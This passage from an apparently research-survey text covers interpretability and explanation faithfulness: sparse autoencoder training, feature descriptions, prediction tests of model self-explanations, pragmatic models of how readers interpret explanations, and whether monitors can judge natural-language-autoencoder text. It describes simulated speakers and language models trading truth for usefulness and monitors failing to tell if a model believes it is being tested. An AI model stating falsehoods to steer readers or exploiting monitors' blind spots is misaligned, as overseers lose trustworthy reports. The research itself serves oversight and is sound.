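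Even when the output matches, the network may reach it in an unusual way. With the output-trained autoencoder in place, activations in later layers were much further from their normal values than with the standard one. The rebuilt state might trigger an operation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore trained the third autoencoder to match all later activations as well as the output, which brought those activations much closer to normal. But it still lost one direction that the standard autoencoder represented faithfully and that mattered little to the output. It could likewise lose a record of the user's occupation that the chatbot never uses.

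Training on outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got similar improvements by training normally and then matching both activations and outputs for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss. A very small correction to a finished autoencoder gave more than half of that improvement, so much of the loss seems to come from one simple error. Fixing such an error needn't make the features better explanations, and tests of the features gave mixed results. For one type of autoencoder, single features became better at identifying known concepts but less useful for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

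Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, found a clearer loss of semantic content. They measured how accurately the best single autoencoder feature identified a user attribute, such as marital status, from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For autoencoders trained to match outputs, this accuracy fell as training data increased. They suggest that matching outputs may be too easy a goal for the autoencoder to keep learning anything new.

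Their own system depends even more on prediction. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts, and a decoder learns to use those concepts to predict the text that follows. After further training, the decoder answers questions about the model, such as which gender it assumes the user has. In one example, a system message implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. Two of the concepts that helped the decoder have automatically generated descriptions about the names Jeff and Luis, which don't appear in the conversation. These descriptions would give a person a false idea of the model's input, even though the concepts are useful to the decoder.

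Substitution is now a standard check on sparse autoencoders, including those trained on models that don't process language. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, reports both how much of each activation its autoencoders fail to reconstruct and how much substituting the reconstructions changes the model's predictions.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

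A list of active features helps a person only if each feature has a description. Usually, a language model writes the description by summarising the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out that this covers only what the feature responds to, and they also derive descriptions from its effect on the model's output. One method amplifies the feature and records which tokens' scores change most. Another, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns the network's final state into token scores.

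The text that activates a feature can differ sharply from the text the model writes when the feature is amplified. One feature becomes active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's description predicts both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model under study continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A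 judge model has to pick which of the three sets of continuations fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Input-based and output-based descriptions each usually did better than the other on the matching test, sometimes by 15 to 30 points. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, input-based descriptions, which are based on activating texts, passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based methods. For one set of Gemma-2 features, input-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the output-based methods. Descriptions that combined all three methods generally did better on both tests than those from any single method.

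Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a description is a complete and accurate account of a feature. The researchers read pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests for 100 Gemma-2 features, with one description based on activating texts and the other on the output matrix. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and in another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. The output test also relies on amplification, which can give a feature an effect it doesn't have at normal strength.

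### Forecasts with and without an explanation

In the prediction test, a model answers a question $x$ with $y$, and a reader then forecasts its answer to a changed question $x'$. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the same reader $P$ make two forecasts, only the second of which uses the explanation $e$:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

If the reader is right in a share $A_0$ of cases without the explanation and $A_e$ with it, the gain is

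$$G = \frac{A_e - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, then $G = 1/3$, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation made the reader's predictions less accurate. This version of the measure comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this kind of test as a special case of faithfulness in which the reader must be a person or a language model judge. The restriction matters because an arbitrary trained program could learn to predict behaviour accurately from gibberish.

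Mayne and colleagues tested how well 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, explained their own answers. Most questions described a person from a real dataset and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. The 7,000 changed questions typically came from the same datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features. Five language models forecast how the tested models would answer the changed questions.

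Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong answer.

An explanation may help predict a model's behaviour and still have little to do with that model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, most of the gain in predictive accuracy remained. It fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They see the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But across the five families, explanations from other families provided about 90% of the gain. Some of these explanations may also have been true of the model being predicted, because different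 models can use similar criteria, but we can't tell which ones from the forecasts.

Readers may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and had them predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers who saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations improved scores only a little. For a classifier of occupations, one method described its concept for dentists with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Readers averaged 0.712 with either method on the set of classes that included dentists.

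Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" stops readers from doing the classification themselves, but it creates another shortcut. An explanation that only revealed which label stood for which class beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model proposes an edit to the input that should change its own answer, and the researchers check whether the answer changes, without involving a reader. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Because rewriting a favourable film review as a hostile one would change almost any classifier's answer, the study also measures how close the edited text stays to the original.

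### Forecasting from internal states

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, directly tested whether explanations of activations help a forecaster. They collected unexpected behaviours of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, mostly from real user conversations, and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma explained the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

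Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation with a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15 points. Some forecasters could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or descriptions of the active sparse autoencoder features. None of these tools improved the forecasts compared with reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the forecaster.

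The tools' explanations almost always included both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. The causal link was explicit in the NLA's text for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that reconstruction rewards text for identifying a state, whether or not the text describes what the state does.

The NLA's text may have been true despite this result. The forecaster could already read the conversation, so a true description of what the model had read would often add nothing. In earlier experiments, the same kinds of tools helped to find behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. Such behaviours often show up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the forecaster needs to know which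 part of the prompt mattered.

### Training models to explain their own computations

One response is to train on the missing information. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as training answers for three tasks:

- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a feature's vector and describes the inputs that activate it.
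- **Activation patching.** The researchers run the target model on "Paris is the capital of", but replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** The target model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts what would happen to the answer without the hint.

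The first task concerns what a feature responds to, and the other two concern what the model does after an intervention. For feature descriptions, the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the comparison was Qwen3-8B. These roles were reversed for the other two tasks.

| Task | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions, judge's score out of 100 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
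| Activation patching, exactly right | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Input ablation, exactly right | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

For feature descriptions, copying the description of the most similar feature in the training set scored 58.5, so the trained explainers had learned to do more than look up the closest match.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. However, a model's advantage in explaining itself may partly come from being able to process the vectors it is given. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0 on feature descriptions, matching the target's own copy. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping between its activations and the target's. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen may be able to work out Qwen's answer without inspecting any internal states, by answering the question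 without the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and on hint questions that they had not trained on. But after training on the same data, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own, so the experiment gave no evidence of privileged access.

Even with an accurate forecaster, the user has to think of the right edit to ask about. An open explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, which helped weak readers predict behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

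### Agreement with interventions and with neural activity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns its definition of faithfulness, agreement with interventions, into a formula. Suppose an intervention changes the score of an output token by $\Delta \ell$, and the explanation implies a change of $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$. The explanation agrees with the intervention if

$$\left|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}\right| \le \xi,$$

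where $\xi$ is the tolerance. The definition covers only valid interventions, those that training has prepared the model for. Replacing a word with a blank is valid for a model that saw blanks throughout training. An edit to a concept's value is valid if it stays within the range that the value normally takes. This would rule out the earlier steering example, which added 5 to a number that always lies between 0 and 1.

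The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, computes each token's score as a sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. An explanation that lists these contributions predicts exactly how changing a concept would affect the score. But the names play no part in the calculation, so swapping the labels "sports" and "cookery" would leave every numerical prediction correct. The paper therefore treats the accuracy of labels as a separate requirement, which it also calls semantic faithfulness. Its example is a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

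*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanations of its own answers with its internal states. It extracts the concepts that an explanation mentions and tests each one, either by trying to decode it from those states or by erasing the direction that represents it and measuring how the answer's probability changes. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass.

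They used decoding for two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The intermediate answer is Ingmar Bergman, and the final answer is Sweden. When four open models got the final answer right, the intermediate answer given in their explanations could be found in their internal states 48% to 69% of the time, and the correct intermediate answer 48% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the models may have gone straight from the film to the country, or the decoding may have missed the intermediate answer.

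For classification, Bhan and colleagues tested concepts by erasure. When Gemma-2-9B classified texts correctly, 96% of the concepts in its explanations passed the erasure test on news articles, but only 56% did on legal documents. Because the study used decoding on one kind of task and erasure on another, it can't show how often a concept is present in the model's states but has no effect on the answer.

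### How test inputs decide which explanations are equivalent

For a prediction test, two explanations are equivalent if they lead the reader to the same forecasts on every test input. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is above a threshold, but the explanation claims that it approves applicants with a degree. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which the two rules disagree. A reader who trusts the explanation is right in a share $1-q$ of cases, so the gain is

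$$G = \frac{(1-q) - A_0}{1-A_0} = 1 - \frac{q}{1-A_0}.$$

If the reader would be right 70% of the time without the explanation, the same false explanation can receive any of these scores:

| Test cases where the rules disagree | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 3% | 90% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% |
| 60% | −100% |

Mayne and colleagues draw most of their changed questions from real data to avoid unnatural cases, such as impossible patients. This makes the average gain more relevant to ordinary use. But if income and education usually go together in the data, few test cases will distinguish a rule based on income from one based on education. Unusual edits can distinguish such rules. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders,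 it steered the car into the men. A test without that swap could have counted the explanation as a success.

Test inputs can also be too far from the original question. Mayne and colleagues cite a case where a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains the answer by comparing their weights. The reader then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is true, the reader can't predict this without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

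The same dependence affects descriptions of what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that an online catalogue listed as "dead" because no text in its collection had activated them. They wrote new prompts based on the features' effects on the model's outputs. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the model's main activations and 9% of those in its MLP layers. The features that responded had seemed dead only because the collection lacked texts that activate them.

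Likewise, "The model believes the user is a doctor" would not improve predictions on a test of dosage questions alone, but it could if the test also included requests for help with a prescription.

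## How a reader interprets an explanation

Readers usually infer more from an explanation than it literally states, so the true sentence about the doctor can mislead them about the chatbot's answer. Linguists have long studied these inferences, and a probability model of them can show when a true description of an internal state will mislead its reader.

### From Grice's maxims to a probability model

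Such inferences rely on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the expectation that people in a conversation will contribute what its purpose requires. He divided it into four groups of maxims. Speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (Quality), and should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity). They should also be relevant (Relation) and be clear and brief (Manner).

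*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) gives an everyday example of an implicature. A listener who hears "We are not in the office on Mondays" concludes that the speakers are in the office for the rest of the week, because they would have mentioned Tuesdays if they were also away then.

The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses this reasoning mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the basic version as three rules. Let $s$ be a situation and $u$ an utterance, and let $t(u,s)$ be 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false.

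$$\text{literal listener: } L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, t(u,s)$$

$$\text{speaker: } S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$\text{pragmatic listener: } L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

The literal listener only rules out situations in which the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the true situation and that take little effort $C(u)$ to produce, such as short ones. The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The pragmatic listener infers the situation from how likely the speaker would be to choose this utterance in each one.

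In the standard example, the speaker wants to point out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely, $\alpha$ is 1 and no word carries a penalty.

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that the speaker would say "blue" for this object | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
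| Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

When referring to the blue square, the speaker uses "blue" and "square" equally often, because each gives the literal listener a 50% chance of finding the object. When referring to the blue circle, the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue", because "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of $\tfrac12 / (\tfrac12 + \tfrac13) = 0.6$.

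The inference gets stronger if the listener thinks the speaker chooses words more carefully. With $\alpha = 4$, the blue square's probability rises to 0.89. Prior beliefs can outweigh the inference. If the pragmatic listener expects the blue circle half the time and each square a quarter of the time, the circle is still the most likely referent after the listener hears "blue", with probability 0.57. A literal listener with the same expectations would give it 0.67.

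When all situations are equally likely, the speaker's rule separates into three factors:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto t(u,s) \times \left(\frac{1}{N(u)}\right)^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(u)},$$

where $N(u)$ is the number of situations in which $u$ is true. Scontras and colleagues match the factors to Quality, Quantity and Manner. No factor corresponds to Relation, since this speaker doesn't consider what the listener wants the information for.

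### Speakers who aim at beliefs and speakers who aim at actions

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) shows why this omission matters. If a friend is about to step into a busy street, mentioning a passing cloud could be just as informative as mentioning an approaching car. A speaker has reason to mention the car instead only if they consider the friend's next decision.

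They compared speakers with different aims in a simulated game. A listener picks one of three objects and earns points for its colour and shape. Green is worth 2 points, for example, and a circle is worth 1. The speaker knows all the values and may state one, truly or falsely. A speaker who aims at belief maximises the probability that the listener assigns to the true values $w$. One who aims at action maximises the listener's expected reward:

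$$U_{\text{belief}} = \ln P_L(w \mid u), \qquad U_{\text{action}} = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u)\, R(a,w).$$

Here $\pi_L(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener picks object $a$ after hearing $u$, and $R(a,w)$ is that object's value. The table shows results for speakers who always make their best choice.

| Speaker's aim | True statements | Reward in the current choice | Average reward over all sets of three objects |
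|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward from the three objects on offer | 49% | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Reward from a choice among all nine objects | 100% | – | 1.28 |

The belief speaker scores poorly because it picks a true statement at random, often about a feature that none of the objects on offer has. The speaker who considers only the current choice exaggerates, perhaps saying that circles are worth 2 so that the listener picks a circle. This works for that choice but leaves the listener with a false belief. A speaker who considers all nine objects always says that green is worth 2, which is true and useful.

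This parallels the earlier result that preserving a listener's reward in every possible game requires preserving its belief. A wider range of decisions makes true statements more useful, but doesn't guarantee that speakers will make them. When the simulated speakers chose less consistently, considering all nine objects raised the share of true statements only from 36% to 53%.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, then tested people. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, describe the set-up. Participants played a tour guide who knows how tasty each colour and pattern of mushroom is, and helped tourists choose from patches of three mushrooms. In one experiment, they could choose any of 30 statements, such as "Spots are +1".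 In the other, they saw a statement whose truth and helpfulness conflicted, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent.

The model gives each statement a truth score $U_T$, which is $+1$ if it is true and $-1$ if it is false, and a relevance score $U_R$, which is the tourist's expected reward. The speaker maximises a weighted average:

$$U = \lambda U_R + (1-\lambda) U_T.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, only truth counts, and if it is 1, only the tourist's reward counts. Suppose a patch holds a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. The tourist initially expects 0 from every feature and usually picks the mushroom that seems best.

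| Statement | True? | Tourist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Green is +2" | Yes | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 0.77 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | 0.99 |

"Green is +2" is true but useless here because no mushroom in the patch is green. At $\lambda = 0.75$, it scores −0.25, while the false "Spots are +2" scores 0.49 and the true and useful "Spots are +1" scores 0.83. The false statement scores higher than "Spots are +1" only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.90.

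Sumers and colleagues found that people traded truth off against relevance by degrees. According to Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a computer implementation of the study, the best-fitting $\lambda$ was 0.55 when participants chose freely and 0.75 when they judged particular statements. Biasing participants towards truth lowered these figures to 0.35 and 0.15, and biasing participants towards relevance raised them to 0.85 and 0.90.

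People make similar trade-offs in daily life. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, observe that someone whose watch reads 3:08 will often say it is 3:10, which is easier to take in and usually just as useful. But Liu and colleagues note that people give the exact time to someone setting a watch.

They also fitted $\lambda$ to language models that are now several generations old. When Llama 2 Chat reasoned before answering, its $\lambda$ rose from 0.68 to 0.90, while GPT-4's stayed at about a third. So a language model that writes explanations may also trade some accuracy for usefulness, and the amount can depend on the model and the prompt.

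Someone who explains an internal state faces the same choice as these speakers. They can try to convey the information that the state carries, which is semantic faithfulness, or try to lead the reader to a good decision. The second aim corresponds to the pragmatic meaning that Andreas and colleagues gave to agents' messages, applied to the reader. It differs from pragmatic faithfulness to the model, which concerns what the downstream components do. For example, a team might delay a launch because someone has told them, falsely, that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses to doctors. If the chatbot has some other serious fault, the delay is a good decision, but the team has a false belief about the model and will predict its answers wrongly.

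### Explanations as answers to "why?"

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, extend the RSA model to explanations, which they treat as answers to "why?" questions. The listener already knows some fact and wants to know what caused it. On their account, "FACT because X" is true in exactly those causal situations where X is an actual cause of FACT:

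$$[\text{FACT because } X] = \{(M,c) : X \text{ is an actual cause of FACT in } (M,c)\}.$$

$M$ is a causal model, a set of rules for how some variables determine others, and $c$ is the particular circumstances. Roughly, X is an actual cause of a fact if the fact would not have occurred without X. The account also needs a definition that covers cases where either of two causes would have been enough. For example, if Alice has been to both sunny Rome and a tanning salon, each counts as a cause of her tan.

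This definition treats all causes equally, but people find some explanations much better than others. Harding and colleagues attribute the difference to what the listener can do with the answer. The listener has a decision problem, which consists of possible actions $a$ and a reward $R(a,M,c)$ for each. After a message $m$, the literal listener chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\beta_L\, \mathbb{E}[R(a,M,c) \mid m]\big),$$

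where $\beta_L$ sets how reliably the listener picks the best action. The speaker chooses the message that should earn this listener the most, and the pragmatic listener reasons about that choice. The goodness of an explanation is the reward that it adds:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\, R(a,M,c) - \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, R(a,M,c).$$

Here $\pi_L$ is how the pragmatic listener acts after the explanation, and $\pi_0$ is how the listener would have acted without one.

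Their main example is a thatched house that catches fire during a drought. Bob has a thatched roof too, and asks Alice why the house caught fire. He considers four causal structures equally likely, and his rewards depend on which one is true:

| | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
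| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose both are needed. Then "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and they are equally informative because each rules out one of the four structures. But only the thatch matters to Bob's decision. The next table applies the formulas with $\beta_L = 1$ and a speaker who always gives the more useful answer.

| What Bob hears | Literal Bob replaces the roof | Literal Bob's reward | Pragmatic Bob replaces the roof | Pragmatic Bob's reward |
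|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | −0.38 | 62% | −0.38 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 73% | −0.27 | 73% | −0.27 |
| "Because there was a drought" | 58% | −0.42 | 27% | −0.73 |

Pragmatic Bob reasons that a helpful speaker would mention the drought only if the thatch played no part, so he usually keeps his roof. The thatch answer has a goodness of about 0.11. The drought answer is true, but its goodness is about −0.35, which makes it much worse for him than no explanation.

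The numbers depend on Bob sometimes making mistakes. A literal Bob who always took the best option would replace the roof whatever he heard. Neither answer would then be more useful than the other, so pragmatic Bob could learn nothing from the speaker's choice.

Harding and colleagues give two other examples in which a listener draws conclusions from what the speaker didn't say. Bob is late to meet Charlie and has also forgotten Charlie's birthday. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she answers, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, but he learns from her answer that the birthday isn't part of the problem, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. In the other, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. The explanation "Because it is scarlet" is true, but the listener will wrongly conclude that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson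 target.

Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. One proposed substitute for that decision is a general one called the manipulation game, in which the listener chooses one variable to change and scores according to how often changing it would change the fact being explained. Suppose 80% of houses are in a drought, 10% have thatched roofs, and the two are independent. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference in 80% of cases and changing the drought in 10%, so a helpful speaker cites the roof. If either is enough, the figures are 20% for the roof and 90% for the drought, so the speaker cites the drought. People show the same pattern in experiments, preferring unusual causes when several are needed and usual ones when any one is enough.

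In the doctor example, the fact to explain might be that the chatbot gave a cautious answer. Changing the user's occupation never changes this, so it scores 0 in the manipulation game. "The model believes the user is a doctor" is true, but a reader who asked why the answer was cautious and is told only this will probably take it to mean "The answer was cautious because the model believes the user is a doctor", which is false.

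### One state, two kinds of listener

An experiment that shows how a network uses an activation doesn't show how people will interpret a description of it. The network's downstream components respond to the activation's numerical values, while readers respond to the words of the description and to their own assumptions about why someone chose them.

The definition of semantic faithfulness used so far assumes a literal listener, a reader who takes the explanation at its word. From the doctor sentence, this reader forms the right belief about the user. A pragmatic reader forms the same belief and also infers that the user's occupation affects the model's answer.

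Suppose a reader initially gives this a 20% chance. The reader also assumes that a helpful explainer would mention the occupation 90% of the time when it affects the answer and 10% of the time when it doesn't. After reading the doctor sentence, the reader's estimate should be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

If the system that wrote the explanation mentions the occupation equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 0.2. The sentence and its literal meaning are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the reader's assumption about the writer.

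*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a similar problem with explanations that are faithful by the usual standard. It distinguishes causal attribution, an account of the steps that led to a decision, from social attribution, the intentions and beliefs people read into those steps. For example, someone who sees a system always translate "doctor" with a masculine form may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

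Some text classifiers combine a selector, which highlights some of the words in a text, with a predictor, which makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers usually count the highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. A reader might take them as a fair summary of the text, as evidence for a decision already made, or as everything that influenced the decision. When both parts are trained on the final task, none of these readings is guaranteed to be correct.

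For example, a classifier might label this review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human examples not to highlight such words. So it highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input, but a reader will think that an unhappy phrase misled the classifier, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

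In other cases, which Jacovi and Goldberg call Trojan explanations, the highlight carries information in a way that readers wouldn't expect. For example, the selector could mark words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained another classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, it guessed one model's decisions correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For three models that sort news into four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in their training prevented it.

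They propose deciding first how people should understand an explanation, then building a system for which that understanding is correct. In their system, the predictor decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same decision, and the system checks that they do. Readers can safely treat these highlighted words as evidence for the decision, but not as everything that influenced it. The equivalent for a description of an activation would be to intervene on the activation and check that it affects the answer before presenting the description as a reason for that answer.

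### Reading text that has no cooperative speaker

Reinforcement learning trains a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to produce text that helps the reconstructor, whereas a cooperative speaker in the RSA model chooses words for their effect on the reader. NLA text still looks like the work of a helpful writer because it is fluent, selective and confident.

Someone who applies Grice's maxims to this text can therefore go wrong in several ways:

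- **Relevance.** The reader assumes that a fact appears because it matters to the answer, when it may appear only because it helps to identify the activation.
- **Omission.** The reader assumes that anything important would be there, as Bob did about the birthday. But a fact can strongly affect the output and still make too little difference to reconstruction to earn a mention.
- **Precision.** The reader assumes that the details matter, as in the pigeon example. If the text says "cardiologist", the reader may conclude that the model would treat a nurse differently.

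Karvonen and colleagues' results show that an explanation's failure to mention a causal link can be very weak evidence that the link is absent. The NLA text in their study omitted the link for 99.4% of the edits that changed a model's behaviour. Suppose a reader gives an edit a 50% chance of changing the behaviour and then finds no causal link in the text. Even if the text never stated a link that didn't exist, the estimate should fall only to $0.994/1.994$, or about 49.8%. A reader who expected the text to mention the link, as a cooperative writer would, would lower the estimate much further.

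The verbaliser also can't adjust its explanation to the stakes of the reader's decision, so an NLA produces the same kind of text for a curious researcher as for a team deciding whether to release a model. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that a considerate speaker should take the stakes into account. In its example, Norma is usually right and believes it won't rain, but she knows that Bob is making a high-stakes decision. Before telling him what she believes, she should consider whether her evidence is strong enough for him to rely on.

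Readers may still be able to infer something beyond an explanation's literal meaning. Facts that account for much of an activation may often affect the output too, and a mention would then be some evidence that the model uses the fact. The pragmatic listener's rule still works if the reader replaces the imagined helpful speaker with the real verbaliser. Researchers could measure how the verbaliser behaves by using interventions to find prompts where the user's occupation affects the answer and prompts where it doesn't, then counting how often the NLA mentions the occupation in each group. If it did so in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, a mention should raise a reader's estimate that the occupation affects the answer from 20% to about 27%, compared with 69% for the imagined helpful speaker.

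More explicit wording would also reduce the need for inference. Naszádi and colleagues simulated listeners who had learned word meanings imperfectly and had to pick out one of five objects. When the speaker expected listeners to infer what was left unsaid, those who did were right 81.2% of the time, against 80.5% for literal listeners. When the speaker assumed a literal listener and so used more words, accuracy rose to 85.6% and 85.5%, respectively. The simulated listeners had a tiny vocabulary, but readers of NLA text also have only a partial grasp of how the verbaliser uses words. For example, "The state encodes that the user is a doctor, and no test has shown whether this affects the answer" is longer but leaves the reader much less to guess.

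## Whether monitors can tell true explanations from false ones

Someone who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the text for an activation reads "The model thinks it is being tested". A monitor, meaning any person or model that judges which claims about a system are true, needs to know whether this is true or whether the model takes the conversation for ordinary use. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) examines whether a monitor can make such distinctions by reading the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

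### One verbaliser and two listeners

Denamganaï treats training and oversight as two games with the same speaker, the verbaliser. In training, the listener is the reconstructor, and the score compares its output with a single activation without considering competing descriptions. In oversight, the listener is a monitor who never sees the activation and uses the verbaliser's text to work out which of several candidate accounts of it is true.

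The verbaliser has no information about which accounts the monitor will compare. If the monitor must decide whether the user is asking about trademarks or copyright, the explanation helps only if it happens to specify which. "The user wants legal advice about protecting their work" might be enough to rebuild the activation closely, but it wouldn't help the monitor choose. The cooperative speaker in the rational speech act model would name the type of law if the listener needed to know it, but NLA training doesn't give the verbaliser candidate accounts or reward it for ruling any out.

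A monitor deciding whether a single account is true is playing the same game, because the monitor is in effect choosing between the account and its negation.

### Why a reconstruction score can't certify the text

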